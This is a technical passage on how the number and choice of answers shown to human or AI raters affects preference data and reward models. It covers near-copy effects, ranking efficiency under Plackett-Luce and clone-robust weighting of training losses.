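They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models: versions of one model (such as two dated releases of GPT-4), different sizes from one generation (such as Llama 3 8B and 70B), and different generations from one lab. A k of 1.37 means the votes are as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a score gap 37% larger. It raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

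| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Kept as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Counted as half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

In the first row, the 95% intervals are 1.20 to 1.76 for versions, 1.14 to 1.34 for sizes and 1.01 to 1.19 for models from one lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that weren't ties, while their results against the same other models imply a win rate of 60.3%.

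Dropping ties could create the effect, because if voters call close contests ties, the remaining votes may look unusually decisive. Voters called a tie in 44% of contests between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The second row of the table comes from a statistical model that estimates the tendency to tie separately from the decisiveness of the other votes. All three multipliers stay above 1, but the version effect falls considerably, so its size depends on how one treats ties. Related models seem to produce both more ties and more lopsided votes when there is no tie.

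One explanation is the correlated error from the bus example. If a voter misjudges two near-copies in the same direction, the errors cancel when the voter compares them, and a small difference in quality decides the vote. In a model with normally distributed errors, the multiplier is

```
k = √[ (1 − r0) / (1 − r) ]
```

where r is the correlation between the errors for two related models and r0 the correlation for unrelated ones. If r0 is zero, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. This is only an interpretation, since voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern.

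The researchers also checked whether the effect came from the timing of votes or the mix of prompts. Arena samples new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors. When they dropped each model's first four weeks, the version multiplier rose to 1.64. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Restricting the data to English, to code or to non-code prompts left all the multipliers above 1.

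A smaller set of 135,634 votes on newer models, from April to July 2025, gives multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ significantly from 1, although the individual estimates are imprecise. In this set the researchers could also compare the models' answers. Similar wording predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning, and once the researchers accounted for wording, knowing that two models were related added little. In an overlapping sample from 2024, similar formatting was the best predictor, and knowing that two models were related still added information.

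Arena's rankings hardly change when the formula allows for these effects, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The predicted odds between related models change more. On held-out votes, uncorrected scores put these odds about 9% too close to even, and a correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halves this error. When the researchers fitted the correction to older votes and applied it unchanged to new releases, they could not show that it predicted the winners any better.

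Unlike experiments with cameras or batteries, Arena votes come from real people comparing chatbot answers. But each score is a model's average across prompts, and each visitor judges answers to their own prompt. Researchers therefore can't use the votes to separate the effect of resemblance between two answers from the effects of voters' differing tastes or of models doing well on different prompts.

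To get closer to reward modelling, Bakshi and colleagues analysed 177,467 of the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon's team released. Many compare two closely related responses to the same prompt, sampled from one policy. They scored each summary rather than each model and found a multiplier of 1.17 for same-policy pairs (interval 1.08 to 1.24). But the estimate was only 1.02 in the portion of the data used mainly to train reward models. Votes were also less decisive when the summaries had similar meanings, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the result inconclusive, so there is no good evidence yet that the Arena multiplier applies to two samples from one policy.

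Another check used MultiPref, a dataset that pairs answers from six models by design, so launch timing can't affect which models are compared. Its 10,461 comparisons, each with four raters, give a multiplier of 1.47 for models of different sizes. The interval is wide, from 0.83 to 2.37, because the data include only one such pair of models.

### Changing the third option for an AI judge

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares pairwise choices with separate scores, but an appendix contains a simple test of option-set effects. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, two Llama 3 models judged four answers in two overlapping sets, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. A reversal occurred when a model put A above B in one set and B above A in the other.

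| Judge | Reversals, A and B first | Reversals, C or D first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B stayed in the same order in both sets, so a change in their order can't explain the reversals. Reversals were more common when the changing answer came first, which suggests that the judge's assessment of A and B depended partly on the text just before them.

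However, the appendix reports no repeats of identical sets. If the judge's replies vary from run to run, some reversals would occur even if the third answer stayed the same. A judge that picked A with probability 0.91 every time would disagree with itself in about 16% of repeats. In another test in the appendix, the two judges gave inconsistent pairwise preferences, choosing A over B and B over C but not A over C, in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases. That test involves more comparisons per case, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but it shows that these judges can contradict themselves even when they see only two answers at a time. The 7 to 17% reversal rate is therefore an upper bound on reversals caused by changing the third answer. It also can't show the direction of any effect, because the third answers weren't chosen to be near-copies, decoys or extremes.

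Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) included the missing noise measurement in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. They tested Jev, an online model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and fixed the materials and analysis code before making 299,463 calls to Jev.

The task was classification. Jev had to match a customer's message with its purpose, from datasets with 77 banking purposes and 150 general ones, or match a news item with its topic. For each text, the researchers first offered only the correct label and its strongest wrong rival, and then added one of five other labels:

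- a label from an unrelated field, as the placebo
- a random label from the same dataset
- a label similar to the correct one
- a label similar to the wrong one
- a paraphrase of the wrong one

They presented the pair in both orders and the set of three in all six orders. They measured shifts only on the 647 of 2,500 texts where both original labels had at least a 5% probability in an earlier run with the full list.

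Identical calls to Jev give slightly different probabilities, so the log-odds would move a little even if the third label had no effect. To correct for this, the researchers squared the shift for each text and subtracted the noise:

```
excess = shift² − ( difference between repeats of the three²
                    + difference between repeats of the pair² ) / 2
```

For example, a shift of 0.30 with repeat differences of 0.20 in both sets leaves an excess of 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. The square root of the average excess measures the typical size of the real shifts, whatever their direction. The next table gives this size for the two customer-message datasets, along with the average shift when the added label came last. A positive average is a move towards the correct label.

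| Added label | Typical shift, 77 purposes | Typical shift, 150 purposes | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated field | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

Run-to-run noise on the same scale was 0.15 to 0.17. The placebo produced a real shift even though it received at most 0.1% of the probability. Without the placebo, a tester would have attributed all of the shift from a similar label to its similarity. Much of the movement cancels out in the averages because the shifts for different texts go in opposite directions.

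The paraphrase is the nearest equivalent of a near-copy. Adding it lowered the correct label's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, because the paraphrase took almost all its probability from the original wrong label. The correct label would have fallen to about 49% if IIA had held and the paraphrase had been as strong as the original wrong label. The paraphrase received about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability. The label similar to the wrong one also drew probability from it, which fits the similarity effect and not attraction. The label similar to the correct one had no clear average effect when it came last.

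These shifts seldom changed which label came first. On the dataset with 77 purposes, adding the paraphrase changed the top choice for about 15% of texts and adding any other label changed it for 5 to 6%, compared with 1% between identical calls. As unrelated labels were added to lengthen the list, the typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to 0.39 with eight and 1.02 with 255.

Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then converts the scores into probabilities, as one might with a reward model's scores. Adding a label changed its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. But the paraphrase also took probability from the correct label, much as the blue bus takes drivers under IIA, so stable odds are not always preferable. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label also made the scores nearly independent of the list, but the highest-scoring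 label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

Each text in these tests had a correct label, and the options were short names, so the tests didn't measure preferences between chatbot answers, and the result can't be used to predict how far a human rater's choice between Short and Full would move. The researchers leave preference tasks, dominated decoys, compromise options and a comparison with people to future work.

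In the judge experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, eight language models answered 200 English chatbot prompts from Arena, and four AI judges from different labs chose the best of two or three answers. In the main comparison, the set held answers from one model, its sibling (another version or size), and a model outside that family. In the placebo version, an answer from an unrelated model of about the same strength replaced the sibling's. The judges made 138,400 judgments, and each answer appeared equally often in each position.

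Pooled over prompts, adding the sibling raised the log-odds of preferring the outsider to the first model by 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16. Estimates for the four judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. This is a small similarity effect, equivalent to raising the outsider's chance of being preferred to the first model from 50% to 52.5%.

Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, and the interval of −0.03 to 0.09 includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each had a shift of 0.12, clearly above zero, while the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative and uncertain. Sibling models also tended to do well and badly on the same prompts, and pooling can create a shift by itself when this happens. Part of the pooled effect may therefore be unrelated to how a judge responds when shown a near-copy.

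The effect within a prompt could be larger for human raters. Sampling four judges repeatedly is more like asking four people the same question many times than like surveying a varied population. The secular and religious answers to the prompt about loss produce a similarity effect because raters want different things, and a single judge's preferences may not vary in that way. The experiment is good evidence about these four judges, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be among people who disagree.

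### People shown more than two options

The closest human evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. Participants wrote a prompt, saw up to four answers on one screen and rated each on a slider from 1 to 100. The answers came from models drawn at random from a pool of 21, so chance determined which sets contained near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues used 7,990 opening turns from 1,396 people and treated the highest-rated answer as the rater's choice.

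Showing raters two versions of the same model may reduce each version's share relative to an outsider. The log-odds of the outsider over one version rose by 0.17 when the other was present, but the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.39 and so includes zero. The estimates were close to zero for different sizes of a model and for other models from the same lab. The effect was clear for one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. When both appeared in the same set, the log-odds of the outsider over Claude 2.0 rose by 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69), which raises the odds by about half.

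The ratings were more informative than the choices. After the researchers adjusted for each model's average, ratings of two versions in the same set had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. A person who rated one version unusually highly tended to do the same for the other. This is the correlated error in the bus example. The researchers calculated that it would produce a shift of about 0.20 for versions, close to the 0.17 they observed.

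PRISM suggests that near-copies may affect people's choices among chatbot answers, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of versions. Each participant wrote their own prompt, so the analysis can't compare different people's choices for the same prompt or rule out the pooling problem. Participants also rated every answer separately, without a developer's guidelines on what to prefer, so a paid rater who has to click on one winner may behave differently.

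No comparable analysis of chatbot answers exists for the compromise and attraction effects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested both effects on product choices made by 501 people and by AI "digital twins" of those people. Each twin was a language model prompted with one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions about their background, personality and preferences. Each person and each twin made three hypothetical purchases based on descriptions of price and quality: one from a pair, one from a set with a decoy, and one from a set that made the target option a compromise. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, with new descriptions that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

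| Change in choice of the target option | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Increase (p = 0.01) | No significant change (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | No significant change (p = 0.38) | Decrease (p < 0.001) |

The human attraction result agrees with earlier findings that decoys work when choosers can compare stated values. The human compromise result is harder to interpret because the regression predicted whether someone chose the target, rather than the target's share relative to its original rival, so it could miss a compromise effect. The same problem applies to the twins' decrease. Even so, the twins and the people responded differently to the same sets.

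Twins also chose the target far more often than people did, whatever the option set. Across all 19 studies in the project, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.20. These results come from one way of building twins and from products rather than text, so they don't show how an AI judge would respond to Short, Full and Padded. They are a reason not to use simulated raters to decide whether a test on people is worth running. A developer who piloted this study only on twins would have missed the attraction effect found in people and seen a negative compromise result that people did not show.

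## Choosing how many options to show

Showing more options at once reduces the reading needed per comparison. A rater who ranks four answers reads the prompt and each answer once, and the ranking contains six pairwise comparisons. To collect the same six comparisons as separate pairs, raters must read the prompt six times and each answer three times. The actual saving depends on what the form records and how well people rank.

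### The cost in rater minutes

Suppose a rater takes half a minute to read a prompt, one minute to read an answer and a quarter of a minute to decide between two answers. These times are assumptions, which a developer should replace with its own timings. A minute would be right for the 240-word answer Full at 240 words a minute. If the rater weighs every pair in the set, ranking K answers takes

```
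minutes = 0.5 + K + 0.25 × K(K − 1)/2
```

Comparing two options takes 2.75 minutes, and ranking four takes 6 minutes. Comparing the six pairs among those four separately would take 16.5 minutes, so ranking seems to cut the time per comparison by nearly two thirds.

But six comparisons taken from one ranking of four answers give less information than six separate comparisons, because some follow from the others. Once a rater has put A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Four answers therefore have only 24 possible rankings, while six separate comparisons can come out in 64 ways, some of them circular. Each comparison from a ranking is still valid on its own. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that rankings and pairs measure the same scores under the Plackett-Luce model, for sets of any size.

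The rater's mistakes and tastes also carry over from one comparison to the next, whereas six raters who judged one pair each would give six people's opinions. If Full recommends hot water for the wine stain and the rater doesn't notice the error, all three comparisons that involve Full may go wrong. A rater who loves brevity will put Short above everything else, and those three comparisons will show only one person's taste.

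Under Plackett-Luce, one can calculate the overlap within a ranking. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters, which here are the scores. A softmax choice among m equally good answers carries 1 − 1/m units of it, so a pair carries 1/2. A ranking of four is a choice among four, then among three, then between two:

```
3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92 units = 3.83 × (1/2)
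```

The ranking is therefore worth 3.83 separate pairs of the same answers. For K answers the general formula is

```
e(K) = 2 × [ K − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) ]
```

| Answers ranked | Minutes | Comparisons in the ranking | Worth in separate pairs | Minutes per pair's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 6 | 3.83 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 10 | 5.43 | 1.47 |
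| 7 | 12.75 | 21 | 8.81 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 18.50 | 36 | 12.34 | 1.50 |

Showing raters four answers instead of two cuts the cost by 43%. Going from four to seven cuts it by only another 8%, and at nine the cost starts to rise because the rater has so many pairs to compare.

Raters also get through fewer prompts when the sets are larger, about 22 an hour with pairs but only 10 with rankings of four. This matters because a reward model has to score answers to prompts that weren't in its training data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that in typical preference data raters compare each answer with only one other. That is far too little to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the model has to predict scores from features of the text. It can learn from more kinds of text if there are more prompts, and from finer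 differences between answers to the same question if there are more answers per prompt. The calculation above doesn't account for this trade-off.

### How InstructGPT handled the overlap

OpenAI's team trained the reward model for InstructGPT on rankings of four to nine answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the team split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the pairs overlapped. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times in that pass.

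The team's solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element and average their losses:

```
loss for one prompt = − average over all pairs of log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) )
```

The model scores each answer once and uses that score in every pair that includes that answer. This saved computation, stopped the overfitting and made the model much more accurate on held-out comparisons, but it added no information about raters' preferences.

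Lambert describes this grouping and averaging as typical for rankings. Averaging also prevents prompts with many answers from dominating the loss. But a ranking of nine answers then counts no more than a ranking of four, although by the calculation above it is worth about three times as much. Datasets with one pair per prompt don't need the grouping.

Some later datasets use an AI judge to rank large sets of answers. In *Are You Sure?* (2024), a paper on repeating rankings to get better preference data, the judge ranked seven answers at a time. It was instructed to explain each answer, in a random order, before giving the ranking.

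### Recording only the winner

When raters pick only the best answer, the label records just the first of the choices that make up a full ranking. With four equally good answers, this label provides as much information as 1.5 separate pairwise comparisons. With nine, it provides as much as 1.78, and the figure cannot exceed 2 however many answers are shown.

If the rater compares each new answer with the best so far, picking the best of four takes 5.25 minutes under the assumptions above. That is 3.5 minutes per pair's worth, compared with 2.75 minutes for an ordinary pair. The rater reads all four answers, but the form doesn't record most of what the rater has learned about them.

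Larger sets can be more efficient when the prompt is long. Ziegler and colleagues used four options to spread the time spent reading the prompt over more answers. By this arithmetic, picking the best of four is more efficient than comparing pairs only if reading the prompt takes longer than reading two answers and making three decisions. In one of their examples, the prompt is an article of up to 1,000 words and the answer is a 100-word summary. At 240 words a minute, picking the best of four takes about 4.4 minutes for the equivalent of one pair, while comparing a pair takes 5.3. In their style tasks, however, the prompts were 32 to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the continuations were 24. Two continuations are about as long as the average prompt, so with decision time added, four options were probably no more efficient than pairs.

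A theoretical result points the same way. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, studied a learner that repeatedly picks k out of n items, sees which one wins under Plackett-Luce, and tries to put all n in nearly the right order. Let ε be the difference in strength that the learner may get wrong and δ the permitted chance of failure. The number of rounds it needs is of the order of

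```
winner only:            (n / ε²) × ln(n / δ)
best m items in order:  (n / (m ε²)) × ln(n / δ)
```

When raters pick only the winner, the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on the set size k. Saha and Gopalan also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can make winner-only labels from large sets more informative than labels from pairs by more than a constant factor. If raters instead rank the best m items in order, the number of rounds falls m-fold. The saving in rater time is smaller, because a round with more items takes longer to read.

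In a robotics experiment, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared rankings with top choices on a driving task and a lunar-lander task. It used 25 questions each and measured how fast the estimates approached the true reward function. Rankings did significantly better with both three and five options. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, which fits the calculation that a ranking of three is worth 2.33 pairs and a best-of-five choice is worth 1.6.

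### How much depends on Plackett-Luce

All these gains assume that raters choose as the Plackett-Luce model describes. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed how to learn scores from rankings under that assumption, with a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. It compared fitting the probability of the whole ranking with splitting the ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did. Both methods converge on the true scores, but with enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives estimates with a smaller variance.

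This result compares two ways of using the same rankings, so it doesn't show that longer rankings are better, although it is often cited in favour of rankings. With n rankings, the error bound for the splitting method shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), whatever the number of answers in each ranking (K). The error bound for the whole-ranking method gets worse as K grows, by a factor of K², though Zhu and colleagues think this comes from a loose proof.

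In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) derived a benefit of larger sets and then questioned it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, comparisons between pairs that share no answer are independent. A ranking of four answers thus yields at least two independent comparisons, such as A against B and C against D, and a ranking of K yields at least K/2, rounded down. To find out only whether A beats B, the learner can fill the set with copies of A and B and get K/2 independent votes from one rater.

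Suppose A beats B two times in three, and the set holds two copies of each. If each copy of A is paired with a copy of B, Plackett-Luce implies that A will win one pair and lose the other in 44% of rankings. No rater would rank identical texts that way. Someone who prefers A will put both copies of A on top, so the second comparison adds no information. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model" and call for models of K-wise choice that suit human feedback better.

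Samples from one policy can be nearly identical, so a ranking of four answers that includes two near-copies of Full is closer in value to a ranking of three.

*Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) weakens one of the assumptions by extending the results on choices from sets to models in which raters' random errors don't follow the Gumbel distribution. It concludes that IIA isn't essential for learning at the best possible rate. But the errors still have to be independent, which they aren't for the red and blue buses, and Wang's objection remains.

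### A test with a vision-language model

Lee, Yi and Oh have since proved that, under the Plackett-Luce model, longer rankings can improve learning if the options are informative enough. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) tested whether such gains appear when a vision-language model supplies the labels.

The experiment trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. As the arm practised, the system stored images of the scene. In each round of training, it drew four groups of images at random and asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank the images in each group by progress on the task. It then updated a reward model on all the labels so far and used that model to train the arm. The groups had three, four or five images, and the baselines used pairs. Each method got labels for 728 groups over 182 rounds. The table gives the average success rate over five runs. Where it shows two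 figures, the first is for a reward model fitted to whole rankings and the second is for one fitted to the pairs within them.

| Labels | Comparisons per run | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each | 728 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of 3 | 2,184 | 74%, 83% | 40%, 44% | 22%, 36% |
| Rankings of 4 | 4,368 | 86%, 84% | 48%, 52% | 41%, 45% |
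| Rankings of 5 | 7,280 | 81%, 89% | 54%, 47% | 26%, 7% |

Rankings of five contain ten times as many comparisons as the pairs but did not consistently perform better. Pairs performed best on Drawer Open, and success on Button Press fell when group size rose from four images to five. These differences are hard to interpret because the standard errors range from 3 to 22 percentage points. The only nominally significant difference between the two ways of fitting, 26% versus 7% on Button Press, had p = 0.045 before correction for multiple comparisons and p = 0.405 after.

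Katkuri and colleagues emphasize that on every task at least one ranking size was competitive with or better than the other methods. But picking the best of three noisy results favours rankings over a baseline with only one size. On Drawer Open, they also tried a single ranking of three per round, which took 182 calls instead of 728. Average success was 49% with whole rankings and 55% with pairs, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

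The study gives no good reason to expect better reward models from larger sets, even when the rater doesn't get tired and each group takes one call. It provides little evidence about text, because raters can see progress on opening a drawer, and there is a right answer.

### What larger sets ask of people

Zhu and colleagues restrict their theory to small sets because people can store and process only a limited amount of information. They cite Saaty and Ozdemir, who recommend comparing no more than seven options. The practical limit may be lower for long answers, since seven answers the length of Full total 1,680 words.

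Raw agreement rates can make larger sets look worse than they are. On choices among four, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Researchers on Stiennon's project, who compared two summaries, agreed 73% of the time. But two people who click at random agree on a quarter of choices among four and on half of choices between two. A common correction is

```
corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)
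```

This correction gives 0.47 for four options and 0.46 for two, so I see no sign that choosing among four is less reliable. The tasks and people also differed, so this isn't a clean test of set size. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure combines all set sizes. Hired raters can also do much worse than researchers with the same four options. Ziegler's hired raters agreed with the paper's authors on 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summary choices, or 0.17 and 0.28 after correction.

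Without good measurements, a developer can still calculate how much extra error would cancel the benefit of a larger set. If raters rank a fraction q of sets at random, the information falls by a factor of (1 − q)² when the answers are about equally good. Under the assumed reading times, rankings of four remain more efficient than error-free pairs until q reaches about 25%. Larger sets can lose their advantage over four with much less error. If raters never rank four answers at random, a q of 3% removes the advantage of five answers, 4% that of seven and 2% that of nine.

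Best-worst scaling recovers most of a ranking with less effort by having the rater mark only the best and worst options in the set. With four answers, this settles five of the six comparisons, all but the order of the middle two. If the two marks match the top and bottom of a Plackett-Luce ranking, they carry as much information as 3.58 separate pairwise comparisons. That is more than double the 1.5 from marking only the best answer, and close to the 3.83 from a full ranking.

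The usual alternative to best-worst scaling is to have raters score each answer, for example from 1 to 7. Scores can show that all four answers are bad, which best-worst scaling can't. But in early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks. This supports comparisons in general, but it doesn't show that people pick the best and worst of four long answers more reliably than they rate them. A developer would have to check that by repeating some questions in both formats.

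### A rule for choosing the number

The developer should first run a pilot with sets of two, three and four answers, timing the raters and including some prompts where one answer is deliberately broken. A rater who ranks at random puts the broken answer above a given sound one half the time, so doubling the rate of that mistake gives an estimate of q. (It catches carelessness but not subtler errors.) The developer can then compare set sizes by

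```
value per minute = e(K) × (1 − q)² / minutes
```

Suppose raters misplace the broken answer in 2% of pairs, 5% of sets of four and 7.5% of sets of seven, so q is 4%, 10% and 15%. With the reading times assumed above, the values are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.50. Showing four options is best here, although seven would be slightly better if raters made no errors.

The result should then decide the number as follows.

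- Show two answers if the form records only a winner, unless the prompt takes longer to read than two answers and three decisions. Pairs are also the better choice when covering many prompts matters more than fine distinctions, or when the developer wants choices that no third answer could have influenced.
- Show three or four if raters will rank them all or mark the best and the worst. Four is a sensible default for answers that take about a minute to read. Three is better if moving to four raises q by more than about 7 percentage points. At least three are necessary to learn which tastes go together, since pairs can't reveal that. *MoPLEx* (2026) reports 43.7% better accuracy in grouping labels by shared preferences when it fits a mixture of ranking models instead of a mixture of pairwise ones.
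- Show five or more only if the pilot finds almost no increase in error over four. This is most likely with answers of a sentence or two, or with an AI judge that gives stable rankings when asked again. The developer should also repeat the test for option-set effects at the larger size, because the shifts in Jev's odds grew as the list got longer.

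## Choosing which answers go into the set

When raters see two answers at a time, a third answer can't influence their choice, but it can still influence the reward model. Training fits an answer's score to all the comparisons that include it, so the score depends partly on which other answers it was compared with.

### How a third answer can reverse a pair

Suppose 55% of raters want a short reply to the question about the wine stain and 45% want a detailed one. There are three candidate answers. A is Short, B is Full, and C is a copy of Full that wrongly recommends hot water. Everyone notices the mistake, so the raters who want a short reply rank the answers A, B, C. The raters who want detail rank them B, C, A, because they prefer a detailed answer with one mistake to a short one. Each rater compares only two answers at a time and always chooses the one they rank higher.

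| | Share of wins against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | | 0.45 |

With only A and B in the pool, A gets the higher score. With C added, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair scores B 0.53 points above A and predicts that B would win 63% of comparisons with A, although B wins only 45%. B gains because it beats C every time, while A beats C only 55% of the time. Every rater here is consistent and nobody has seen all three answers together, even though the result resembles the attraction effect.

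The totals in the table are Borda counts. In a Borda election, a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the training data don't record, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their average share of wins against the pool. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models satisfy these conditions only roughly, so their scores only tend to follow this order.

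If all raters shared one set of Bradley-Terry scores, ranking answers by average wins would give the same order as ranking them by score, whichever answers were in the pool. The pool can matter because of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model. One example is the rater's identity. Another is the rater's instructions, if the developer merges data from raters told to choose the more helpful answer with data from raters told to choose the less harmful one.

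B wins only because the developer happened to include a faulty copy of it, which is a poor reason to prefer detailed answers. One can still defend B as the winner, because no rater puts it last, while 45% put A last.

Including C in the pool also gives raters a reason to lie. If those who prefer A said they preferred C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, leaving A on top. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this kind of incentive is a general feature of the method. Paid raters have little to gain from lying, but users with a stake in a chatbot's answers might benefit.

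### A simulation with three colours

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of reversal on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The prompt asked for a favourite colour. Three fifths of a simulated population preferred blue, then red, then green, and two fifths preferred red, then green, then blue. The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from this population, fitted a reward model and trained the language model against it with PPO.

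The trained model nearly always answered blue, the majority's favourite, when the comparisons covered only red and blue, but it nearly always answered red when they also covered green. Everyone prefers red to green, but two fifths of the population prefer green to blue. As a result, the shares of the population that prefer red to each of the other two colours add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for blue.

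The researchers also trained a model towards the maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for giving each answer that no other set would beat in more than half of comparisons. An answer that beats every other by majority vote gets all the probability. Blue does so whether or not green is an option, and the model nearly always answered blue in both cases. The researchers then divided the population into three equal groups so that the majority preferences formed a cycle, with each colour losing to another. The maximal-lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained on reward scores settled on a single colour.

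The simulated raters never made mistakes, and they compared each pair of one-word answers hundreds of times. The simulation therefore confirms that the reversal still happens with real training, but it doesn't show how often it happens with chatbot answers. The maximal lottery also doesn't assign each answer a score, so it doesn't help a developer who needs a reward model.

### Near-copies in the pool

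In 1987 the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman called candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them, and proposed that adding a clone should never change whether the winner comes from the group of clones. B and C are clones, since no rater puts A between them. The Borda count fails Tideman's test because adding C changes the winner from A to B.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapted the idea to reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each answer as a point in space, for instance by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. They assume that every rater gives similar rewards to answers that are close together. A training method is then robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance, there is a distance such that adding an answer within that distance of an existing one changes no existing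 score by more than the tolerance. The scores of the two near-copies must also differ by no more than the tolerance.

Standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails this test even for exact copies. The proof uses three answers and three groups of raters, and the researchers later acted out the same pattern with descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food:

- 40% of raters prefer romance, then art, then food.
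- 30% prefer food, then romance, then art.
- 30% prefer art, then food, then romance.

Within each group, the odds are 10 to 1 between neighbours in the ranking and 100 to 1 between first and last. Romance has the highest total until the developer adds an exact copy of the food answer. Art beats food 64% of the time and romance beats it only 45% of the time, so the second food answer helps art more. The last column of the table shows what happens if each of the two copies counts for half. (The totals include half a win for each answer against itself.)

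| Answer | Three answers | With a copy of food | With each copy counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Art | 1.50 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| Food | 1.41 | 1.91 | 1.41 |

The solution that Procaccia and colleagues propose does this kind of discounting automatically. It multiplies each term of the usual loss by the weights of the two answers:

```
loss = − sum over all x, y of  w(x) · w(y) · P(x beats y) · log σ( s(x) − s(y) )
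       + a small weighted penalty on large scores
```

The weight w(x) is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to x than to any other answer in the pool. Suppose the space is a unit square and three answers sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9,1), the third answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-copy gets 0.395. The weights of the other two fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its near-copy together have a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the third answer had alone. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method meets their definition.

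They then tested the weighted loss on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate the three groups of raters. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used descriptions focused on romance, art and food, and the other also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of the food ones. With standard training, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics hardly changed.

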